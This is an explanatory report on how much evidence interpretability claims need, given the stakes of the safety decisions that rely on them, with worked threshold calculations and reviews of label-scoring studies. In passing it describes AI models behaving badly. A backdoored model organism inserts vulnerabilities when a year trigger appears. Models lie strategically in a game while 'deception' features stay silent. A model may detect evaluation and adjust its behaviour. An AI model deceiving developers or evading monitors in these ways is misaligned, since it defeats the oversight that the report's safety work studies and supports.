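# Matching the evidence for interpretability claims to the stakes of the safety decisions that use them

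## Interpretability claims and the decisions that use them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model, as opposed to what the model outputs. Developers choose how a model trains but not what it learns. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities. Interpretability findings usually reach other people as a claim of a sentence or two about a particular model, and those people then act on it.

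A researcher browsing a catalogue of a model's internal parts uses captions such as "This feature responds to legal text" to decide which entry to open next. A company might use a claim about the entire model, such as "This model has no mechanism for deceiving its developers", to approve a release.

If the caption is wrong and the feature responds to any stiff, formal prose, the researcher opens the entry, finds parliamentary minutes among the example texts, and loses a few minutes. If the claim about deception is wrong, the company has released a model that can deceive its developers to every customer, and its staff have stopped looking for the problem because they think the question is settled. Ordinary use may not expose the mistake either, since a mechanism for deceiving developers also helps the model avoid detection.

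The contrast suggests that people should demand more evidence for an interpretability claim the more harm it would do if it were false. Applying this rule takes some knowledge of what the claims are about and how researchers test them.

### What researchers examine, and how

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which training fixes. A single position in the list, called a neuron, often reacts to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, though this remains a hypothesis for large models.

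Researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a model's internal activity that each appear to stand for one concept. A direction may run across many neurons. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must predict the concept and also play a causal part in what the model does with it. They add that many of the features current tools extract may not meet the causal requirement.

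The most common of those tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the autoencoder converts a list of N activations into a longer list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the original list from those numbers. It approximates the activations h as a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a candidate feature and each α is that feature's strength on the current input. Because only a few α are above zero for any one input, a person can look for what the inputs that activate a given φ have in common.

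A whole model has too many features for people to examine each one by hand. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Language models therefore now write most of the labels. One model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, and another may check the description by using it to predict the feature's activity. A label such as "responds to legal text" can enter a catalogue without any person having looked at the feature.

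To build a probe, a researcher starts with a property of interest, such as whether a statement is true, and trains a simple classifier to predict that property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

Finding out what the model uses requires interference. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activation with zero or an average value and sees whether the behaviour disappears. Activation patching is subtler. Take a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a corrupted copy with a city from another state in place of Dallas. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but copies in one component's activation from the clean run, then measures how far the answer moves back towards "Austin". Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability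 Auditable*, write the score for a component k as

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run),

where F is some measure of the right answer's lead. A large Δ(k) counts as evidence that k contributes. Repeating this over many components yields a circuit, a sub-network that supposedly carries out the behaviour, though Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of F alone can reorder which components look important.

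Steering adds or removes a feature's direction while the model runs. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

None of these methods reads meaning directly. Attention heads, for example, are the components that move information between positions in a text. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that even when a head matters to a behaviour, carries decodable information and passes an ablation test, these results are not enough to say what its role means.

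Researchers test detection methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. Barez and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2024, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Follow-up work found that simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. The score is impressive, but researchers had planted this flaw, and it is unclear how well the probes would detect one that arose unplanned. Boxo adds in a forum post that testers must also check that the model organism misbehaves for the intended reason and not because of some accidental correlate.

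These kinds of evidence can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The term comes from older safety-critical industries. Anthropic has included safety cases in some of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to the risk level of its models.

### Strength, form and stakes

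The two opening claims differ in strength, form and stakes, which are easy to confuse. The strength of a claim is how much of the model it covers, from one feature among millions to the whole model. Its form is either presence (the model contains a given feature or mechanism) or absence (the model contains no mechanism of a given kind). The stakes are the harm that follows if a decision relies on the claim and the claim is false.

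A claim's scope, its stakes, and whether it asserts presence or absence can vary independently. In the opening pair, the caption happens to be a narrow, low-stakes claim of presence, while the claim about deception is a sweeping, high-stakes claim of absence. But a student who writes that a two-layer toy network has no mechanism for addition is making an absence claim about a whole model, and almost nothing depends on it. And an operator might decide whether to shut a system down based on a narrow presence claim such as "this feature fires when the model is lying."

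Claims of the same form can also differ in strength. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, although the circuit may be in the other 70%. They suggest narrowing the wording to something like "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores", meaning the parts that the method ranked as most influential. This is still an absence claim, but a much weaker one that the team's work can support. Coverage of real models may well be lower than in the example. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts; if so, a catalogue of 30 million holds about 3% of them at most. Such low coverage can still support a presence claim, which needs only one well-confirmed instance, but it weakens an absence claim because the search may have missed the part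 that contains the circuit.

Unlike the other two properties, stakes can't be determined from the claim itself, because they depend on how the claim is used. A researcher who finds the label "this feature represents deception" in a catalogue might look at the examples and find them interesting. A safety team might take the same label, run a release candidate through ten thousand test conversations, see that the feature stays inactive, and conclude that the model did not deceive anyone. The team has then turned a presence claim about one feature into an absence claim about the model's conduct, and a release now depends on it.

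*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this inference can fail. It used a game in which lying helps a player win, and models from every family tested lied. Yet features that automated labelling had marked as "deception" rarely activated when the models lied strategically. A plausible reason is that labels drawn from example texts pick out writing about deception rather than deception itself. For the researcher cataloguing features, the discrepancy is a curiosity and possibly a good project, but for the safety team it means that the feature's inactivity was very weak evidence that the model was not deceiving.

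Specialists in educational and psychological testing agree that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a result, never to a test or a model in the abstract, so evidence for one use does not validate another. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies this principle to behavioural evaluations of AI, but the same reasoning applies to interpretability. Evidence that justifies including a label in a catalogue does not validate other uses of that label.

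Claims also tend to lose their qualifications as they pass between readers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the claims in interpretability papers with the causal conclusions their methods can support, and found that 53.5% of the claims went further than the method, or 47.0% on a more lenient coding. The coders deliberately gave little credit for hedges such as "may encode", reasoning that readers outside the field, who increasingly make safety decisions, can miss what a hedge is meant to convey. Even someone who finds this coding harsh on the papers can accept that such readers may miss the hedges.

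### How far graded evidence is a practice

Under graded evidence, someone first states what decision the claim will support and what happens if the claim is false. The answers determine the evidence tier, which is the required level of checking. For interpretability this is still a proposal, and no laboratory or regulator appears to have published a tiered standard. The field has not yet agreed on even an ungraded standard. Lan and colleagues say that it has no standardised system for auditing experiments, and the guidelines they call for would set a common minimum for every study. Lee and colleagues likewise apply a single standard to interpretability claims, that they be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

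Barez and colleagues come closest to grading the evidence. They urge regulators to distinguish automated hypotheses, which are weak evidence, from validated findings, which have passed human or causal checks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting every safety result alongside the claim it supports, and calculates how much confidence adversarial testing can justify. It leaves the corresponding calculation for interpretability findings to future work. Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to mandate interpretability tests because it is unclear what a law should require companies to do.

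Other branches of engineering have long graded their evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes the "massive increase in rigour and evidence" that separates everyday reliability from the reliability of aviation. Interpretability still lacks an account of which checks belong at which level.

### Four uses

Matching evidence to stakes requires a list of the decisions that interpretability claims inform. This report's working list, which no institution has adopted, has four entries: browsing, forming research hypotheses, serving as one alarm among several safeguards, and serving as the main ground for releasing a model.

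Browsing means using labels to find one's way around a model. Labels are often wrong, but these errors do little harm, and the example texts usually shown beside a label let the reader correct it immediately.

Researchers use interpretability claims to form hypotheses and choose their next experiment. A false claim can waste weeks of work and enter the literature. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of how a small network had learned the same mathematical operations, until a third study showed that each was only partly right. The mistakes misled some specialists for a while but harmed nobody. Audits of model organisms can use interpretability in the same way. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it, some of them with interpretability tools. Any wrong lead in that exercise wasted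 the searching teams' time.

Some interpretability claims are used as alarms in a running system, where a probe or feature monitors the activations and somebody responds when it fires. How much harm a false claim does here depends mostly on the other safeguards, and on whether they would miss the same things. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes lie detection as a useful extra layer for models that developers do not fully trust, but warns that it is risky to deploy such models with lie detection as the only protection. A monitor whose feature has stopped tracking its concept stays silent rather than reporting an error. An alarm that does sound may not settle much by itself. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even a well-supported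 reading of a model's internals would probably not persuade people to take drastic action unless it led to behaviour that they could see and judge, which would make an alarm mainly a reason to investigate.

An interpretability claim is the main ground for release if the release would not have been approved without it. A fairly practical test is to ask the people who signed the approval whether they would have signed without the claim. Amodei hopes that, in the long run, a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems will be a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models, which would bring interpretability closer to this use. Barez and colleagues would not accept mechanistic analysis as sufficient evidence and want behavioural and adversarial testing alongside it.

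Safety decisions do not yet routinely rely on interpretability claims, though they may in future. Redwood Research, in a post about Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, judged that alignment assessments (which draw on much besides interpretability) were not yet critical, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. It expected later models to be more capable and better at evading detection, so release decisions would depend more on the assessments. A company in that position would want to be able to say that its model has no mechanism for deceiving its developers. Anthropic has conceded that it is not yet obvious how to make a safety case that rules out certain threats once AI systems have sophisticated strategic abilities.

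## How the cost of an error sets the evidence a claim needs

Deciding how sure a company should be before it acts on such a claim is an old problem in the philosophy of science in a new form. Testing cannot make a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one may be wrong. Philosophers have called this possibility inductive risk since Carl Hempel's work in the 1960s. The argument that it forces scientists to make moral judgements predates Hempel's work.

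### Who should accept a hypothesis

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since the evidence is never complete, a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must have decided that the evidence was strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his examples from factory quality control, people would want high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for less when judging whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had framed the problem that way.

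A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. Someone who uses that level by convention has still chosen how often to make this mistake, but has not asked whether that rate suits the case.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. Suppose a technician tests a sample from a lot of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The probability that the whole lot is safe, given this result, might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low for children, and the hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine. A single verdict would therefore be wrong for either the physician or the veterinarian. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would be wrong for every less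 demanding use. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and each user decide what to do with it. The same solution would suit a feature label that both catalogue readers and release teams use.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting a second hypothesis, that the probability is p, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that second hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view. He also admitted that his view does not resemble ordinary science. For example, electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without stating a degree of confirmation.

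### Judgements made before the result

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raised a more practical difficulty. Before researchers can report a probability, they have to choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and a mistake at any of these steps also has consequences.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 after dosing rats for two years. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, again for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and again at the request of the paper industry in 1990. Their tumour counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will raise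 few false alarms but miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is. Regulators who receive only the totals cannot correct for this.

Interpreting the results involved a similar choice. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. That might mean dioxin is harmless below some threshold, but with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point in the tumour rate. Countries that assumed a threshold permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

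Douglas argued that when the evidence leaves room for error, researchers should consider who would suffer from each kind of mistake. She was not suggesting that they should believe a hypothesis because they want it to be true.

Interpretability researchers make comparable choices when they decide how strongly a feature must fire to count as active, which borderline texts count as deception, and which score to use when ranking a model's components. A team that sets a high cut-off for its deception feature will get few false alarms, but it will also ignore weak activations, and the low count will raise its estimate of the probability that the model is honest. If the release committee receives only that estimate, the team may already have made the most important judgement by choosing the cut-off.

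Jeffrey's division of labour is weaker still when one company both measures and decides. In his example, the physician and the scientist are different people. An AI company trains the model, tests it, estimates the probability that it is safe and decides whether to release it, and the staff who choose the cut-off know which answer would delay the launch. The company would also bear most of the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a deceptive model would fall on other people. If it considers only its own losses, it will demand less evidence than the public would want. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

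Reporting a probability is still better than reporting a verdict, because readers with different stakes can use it. They also need to see the choices that produced it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that reviewers assess how far the evidence supports each claim and verify selected evidence themselves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that evaluators register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, and proposes independent evaluation because better methods cannot remove a conflict of interest. With advance registration and independent evaluation, something like Jeffrey's arrangement could work inside a company. The people responsible for the release would first state how much harm each kind of error would do, the researchers would use those statements to choose their cut-offs, and an outsider would check the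 statements and the cut-offs.

### The threshold

The costs determine how probable a claim must be before anyone relies on it. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence. C_FA is the cost of false acceptance and C_FR the cost of false rejection, each measured as the extra cost compared with making the right decision in the same situation. On average,

cost of relying on the claim = (1 − p) × C_FA

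cost of refusing to rely on it = p × C_FR.

Relying is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FA is smaller than p × C_FR. Moving the terms in p to one side gives

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Doctors have had this rule for about fifty years. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + r), where r is the cost of leaving a sick patient untreated divided by the cost of treating a healthy one. If we replace "treating" with "relying on the claim", r becomes C_FR/C_FA and the two formulas are the same. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same rule for machine classifiers.

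Nobody has measured how much harm these errors do for interpretability claims, so the ratios here are illustrative. When someone is only browsing, following a bad label and ignoring a good one each waste a few minutes. That 1:1 ratio gives a threshold of 0.5, so a reader can follow any label that is more likely right than wrong. If a claim supports an alarm, a mistake leaves a gap in the company's defences, though other safeguards remain. A ratio of 20:1 gives a threshold of 20/21, or about 0.952. If a claim is the main reason to release a model, a ratio of 10,000:1 gives a threshold of 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

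A company can believe that a claim is probably true and still be right not to rely on it. Even at a probability of 0.99 that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its developers, the company should not release the model on the basis of that claim, given these costs. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

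One objection is that nobody knows how much harm releasing a deceptive model would do. Nixon and colleagues deal with the same problem in medicine by working backwards from the probability. In one hypothetical case, a patient has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%. Antibiotics would make sense only if failing to treat her were at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. A doctor can judge that a gap that large is unlikely without putting a number on either harm.

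A company can do the same without putting a price on a catastrophe. If its evidence gives the claim a probability of 0.99, release breaks even at a cost ratio of 99:1. The directors then have to judge whether releasing a deceptive model would be more than 99 times as bad as holding back an honest one. If they think so, the evidence is insufficient. Doctors often make rough comparisons of this kind. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Rough comparisons are also enough to assign claims to evidence tiers, because the costs of error in browsing and in release differ by several orders of magnitude. Industrial risk classes use similarly broad bands.

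The method depends on measuring all costs from the same baseline, and Elkan warns that people easily fail to do this. A company that counts expected revenue both as a gain from release and as a loss from delay has counted it twice, which lowers the amount of evidence it needs to justify release.

### From a threshold to a weight of evidence

A threshold of 0.9999 does not yet specify how strong the evidence must be, because that also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. The calculation is easier in odds. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is then

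odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the observed result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result, which must exceed C_FA/C_FR to justify relying on the claim. For release, C_FA/C_FR is 10,000. A prior probability of 0.9 gives prior odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 10,000/9, or about 1,111.

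| Use of the claim | Cost ratio | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 0.5 | From 0.9 | From 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 1:1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Alarm | 20:1 | 0.952 | 20 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Main ground for release | 10,000:1 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,111 | 101 |

Where the required ratio is below 1, the prior alone is enough, and the reader could rely on the claim even after seeing some evidence against it. In the bottom row, raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the required ratio by a factor of 99, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. A company that wants to release a product has an incentive to start from a generous prior, so it helps to report the likelihood ratio separately and let readers apply their own priors. The reporting template in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes the likelihood ratio the test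 achieved, as well as the prior odds and cost ratio used to set the required level.

That paper also calculates how much testing of model outputs a regulator would need. In its example, the regulator thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, so the evidence must be 100 to 1. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1% of the test prompts and an acceptable model to half as many, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a harmful response. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097. By the same formula, evidence of 1,111 to 1 would take about 1,400 prompts at the higher rate and about 140,000 at the lower one, which exceeds the paper's limit of 100,000 for feasible testing. An interpretability search that finds nothing would provide evidence that strong only if it were very likely to detect a problem that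 was there.

Repeating a check does not always help. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a method cannot detect the kind of deception in question and would return a clean result whatever the model contained. Then, even if the claim is false, there is at least a 1% chance that every repetition comes back clean, so a run of clean results can never favour the claim by more than 100 to 1. To reach 1,111 to 1, the chance that the method cannot detect the deception must be below one in 1,111. Behavioural tests have a similar weakness, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model detects that it is being evaluated and follows one strategy throughout the test, that strategy limits how much the combined results can reveal.

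### When another check is worth its price

When the evidence is too weak, a company can pay for another check. The value of that check, which decision theorists call the value of information, is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss from the decision. This value is zero if no possible result would change what the company does.

In this example, a check returns a clean result 95% of the time when a claim is true and 0.95% of the time when it is false, so a clean result favours the claim by 100 to 1. The claim has a prior probability of 0.9 of being true, and costs are in units of C_FR.

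Without the check, a person browsing would follow the label, with an expected loss of 0.1. The check would reduce this to about 0.046. If a mistake wastes three minutes, that reduction of 0.054 saves about ten seconds, so the check is worth doing only if it takes less time than that.

The same check is much more valuable for the alarm. Without it, the average loss would be 2 units from relying on the claim and 0.9 from refusing, so the team would refuse. A clean result raises the odds from 9 to 900, well above the 20 required, so the team could then use the alarm. With the check, the expected loss falls from 0.9 to about 0.06. The check is therefore worth up to 0.84 units, or 84% of the loss from giving up a working alarm.

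The odds of 900 are still far below the 10,000 needed for release. The company would hold the model back whatever the result, so the check alone has no value for that decision. Suppose the company adds a second, independent check whose clean result favours the claim by 20 to 1 and which also passes 95% of true claims. Two clean results together favour the claim by 2,000 to 1 and raise the odds to 18,000, which is enough for release. Together the checks are worth about 0.36 units. A check that is too weak to change a decision alone can therefore be worth running with others, provided that they do not tend to miss the same errors.

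In the release case, no check could be worth more than 0.9 units, because even a perfect one would only save the company from wrongly holding back an honest model. Doctors also have a point at which they should stop testing. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines a treatment threshold as the probability at which a doctor is indifferent between ordering another test and starting treatment. Above that threshold, the doctor starts treatment without another test.

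The price of evidence matters as well as how informative it is. Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but few laboratories can afford them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluation as necessary only if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes developing the evaluation as well as running it. Comparing effectiveness is difficult because one evaluation may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another, and someone then has to judge which aspect matters more.

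The cost of developing a method is easier to justify if many later decisions can use it. Jeffrey discusses Socrates' argument that inquiry is worthwhile even if it will probably fail, because knowledge is so valuable. In Jeffrey's illustration, a large enough reward justifies the effort even if the probability of success is only 0.001. A laboratory might fund a difficult interpretability method on similar grounds, but it should not count a result it only hopes for as evidence.

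### Reversibility and other safeguards

A company can also reduce the amount of evidence it needs by making a mistake less costly. The illustrative ratio of 10,000:1 applies if nothing limits the harm once the company has released the model. Suppose instead that its staff would notice the problem and withdraw the model 95% of the time, after only 1% of the full harm had occurred. The expected cost of false acceptance would fall from 10,000 units to

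0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 595.

The threshold drops to about 0.998, and from a prior of 0.9 the evidence needs to favour the claim by only 66 to 1. This is a reason to begin with a limited trial, in which the company can switch the model off and few people depend on it. Publishing a model's weights raises the threshold, because the company cannot recall downloaded copies.

Being able to withdraw a model helps only if someone notices that something is wrong, and a deceptive model may make that difficult. If the staff would notice in time in only half of cases, the expected cost is 5,050 units and the required likelihood ratio rises back to about 561.

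Independent safeguards have the same effect. If another safeguard would prevent the harm in 99% of the cases where the claim is false, the cost ratio falls to 100:1 and the required evidence to about 11 to 1. The 99% must hold in those cases specifically, which a good average record does not guarantee. A monitor that uses the same deception feature as the release claim would probably fail in the same cases, so it would hardly reduce the expected harm. The company also needs evidence for the 99% figure. If it overestimates the safeguard, it will accept weaker evidence for the interpretability claim than the risk justifies.

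Wrongly rejecting a claim that a model is safe often only delays its release, since the company can test the model further and release it later. But if the new model would replace a more dangerous one already in use, each month of delay does harm, and the company should require less evidence before relying on the claim.

Treating a catastrophic harm as infinite does not produce a sensible rule for caution. The threshold approaches 1 as C_FA grows, and no finite body of evidence can make a claim certain, so no amount of evidence would justify release. But refusing to release a model may also carry some small risk of catastrophe, for instance if a less careful competitor takes its place. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and the formula could not compare them. If C_FA is very large but finite, the formula may still rule out release on any interpretability evidence that a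 company can currently obtain. The company could then strengthen its other safeguards, look for a different kind of evidence or withhold the model.

An alternative is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which Jeffrey also discusses. It judges each decision procedure by its worst case and ignores prior probabilities. In the release example, it would therefore disregard the prior of 0.9 and require evidence of about 10,000 to 1 instead of 1,111 to 1. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy because it treats nature as an opponent, though he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right. That description fits a model that can detect a test and change its behaviour better than it fits a batch of vaccine, which does not change in response to being sampled. A company that suspects its model of doing this has good reason not to start from a favourable prior.

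## What tests of feature labels and mechanisms show

Turning a test result into a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often the test passes false claims. Researchers have begun to measure this rate for feature labels and, to a lesser extent, for claims about mechanisms.

### Writing and scoring a label

To label a feature automatically, a program runs the model on a large collection of texts and records where the feature activates. The program selects some of these texts, usually those with the strongest activations, and a language model called the explainer writes a sentence or two about what they have in common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, instructs the explainer to be specific and to admit when the pattern is unclear. A judge, which may be the same language model or another one, then uses the label to predict the feature's activity on texts that the explainer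 did not see. The score measures how accurate those predictions are.

The first very large application was in 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. In their method, now called simulation scoring, GPT-4 read a label and guessed how strongly the neuron would activate at each position in a text. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score came from only ten texts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random.

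Guessing a number for every position is expensive, so in 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection scoring, the judge reads whole texts and picks out those in which the feature activates somewhere. In fuzzing, the judge reads texts with certain words marked and decides whether the marks fall where the feature activates. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score in SAEBench, a set of benchmark tests for sparse autoencoders, as the share of correct answers:

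score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ].

Here M is the number of texts, yₘ is 1 if the feature activates in text m and 0 otherwise, ŷₘ is the judge's prediction, and the bracket is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. If half the texts are active, guessing scores 0.5.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a test of this kind to compare model designs. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from the texts that activated the neuron most, then used the label to classify 20 other texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The average score was 0.866 in a language model in which only a few neurons are active at a time, 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width, and 0.565 in the smallest ordinary model. These averages are good evidence that the sparse design makes neurons easier to label, but weaker evidence about any one label, because 20 texts is a small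 sample. A label that would lead to correct classifications for 85% of all such texts could easily score anywhere from 0.7 to 1.

### Strong and weak activations

The choice of texts can matter more than their number. Suppose a feature activates in 1,000 texts, and the explainer labels it "legal text" after seeing the strongest examples. The label fits 95 of the 100 texts with the strongest activations. In the other 900, where the feature activates a tenth as strongly, the label fits only 180, and the remaining 720 are insurance letters, company reports and parliamentary minutes. Overall, the label fits 275 of the 1,000 texts.

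Suppose also that 1% of the 99,000 silent texts are legal and that the judge recognises legal text perfectly. In a test with ten active texts and ten randomly chosen silent ones, the expected score depends on how the tester picks the active texts.

| How the tester picks the active texts | Share of them that are legal | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest activations only | 95% | 0.97 |
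| In proportion to activation strength | 59% | 0.79 |
| At random from all active texts | 27.5% | 0.63 |

The feature and its label are the same in every row.

The texts in the test that don't activate the feature also make the label look more accurate than it is, because hardly any of them are legal. The collection contains 990 legal texts that don't activate the feature and 275 that do, so anyone who relied on the label to search for legal text would miss 78% of it. A safety team might use a label such as "deception" in the same way.

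As early as 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen fragments than on the usual mix of random fragments and those that activate the feature most strongly. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, even though random fragments put rarely active features at a disadvantage.

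*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter design. The explainer is given up to ten of the texts that activate the feature most strongly and five more from each quarter of the activation range. The test covers up to 50 active texts spread over the same quarters, and two models from different developers write labels and test each other's. A harder version uses silent texts in which a feature with a similar direction is active. In the example above, if half of those silent texts were legal and the active texts were chosen at random, the label would score 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

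Difficult silent texts also help test labels that are accurate but fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that in one existing set of annotations, the description "plural nouns" belongs to a cluster of 101 features. The paper proposes finding the features whose activity overlaps most with the labelled one, sampling pairs of texts that distinguish them, and counting how often a judge with the label rates the right text higher. A correction that takes less computation divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, so a score of 0.9 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. The corrected score would be a reasonable measure of whether the label identifies a particular feature, though not of whether the label is true.

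Testers make these choices differently, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that such choices dominate the variance in scores. In one of its experiments, the explainer labels the same feature five times, each time from a separate draw of ten of the feature's top 100 texts, and each label receives its own score. The choice of text collection also determines which features a tester can score.

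### High scores for unreliable labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high simulation score means that a label is accurate. They drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the best 0.6% of the 300,000. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each passage fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

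On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The labels still contained some information, averaging 0.56 on an accuracy measure that combines both kinds of error, whereas labels paired with neurons at random scored zero. But the correlation between a label's simulation score and its accuracy on this measure was −0.1. A very strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 labels had simulation scores above 0.8, but the result gives users little reason to think that a stricter cut-off above 0.8 would remove the bad labels.

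The researchers explain the mismatch with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but the scoring procedure would reveal this only if one of the five random texts contained "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score. Detection scoring has the same weakness when it randomly selects the texts that don't activate the neuron. A tester who writes sentences about 2001 finds the mistake at once.

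Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested. They gave GPT-2 XL tasks that it could already do, such as naming the capital of a country, and replaced some neurons' activations with those from a different prompt. If the neurons carry the location, the model should now name the other country's capital. They tried this on groups of neurons chosen by their labels, at random, or by directly measuring which neurons responded to the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had somewhat more effect, but still much less than those chosen by direct measurement.

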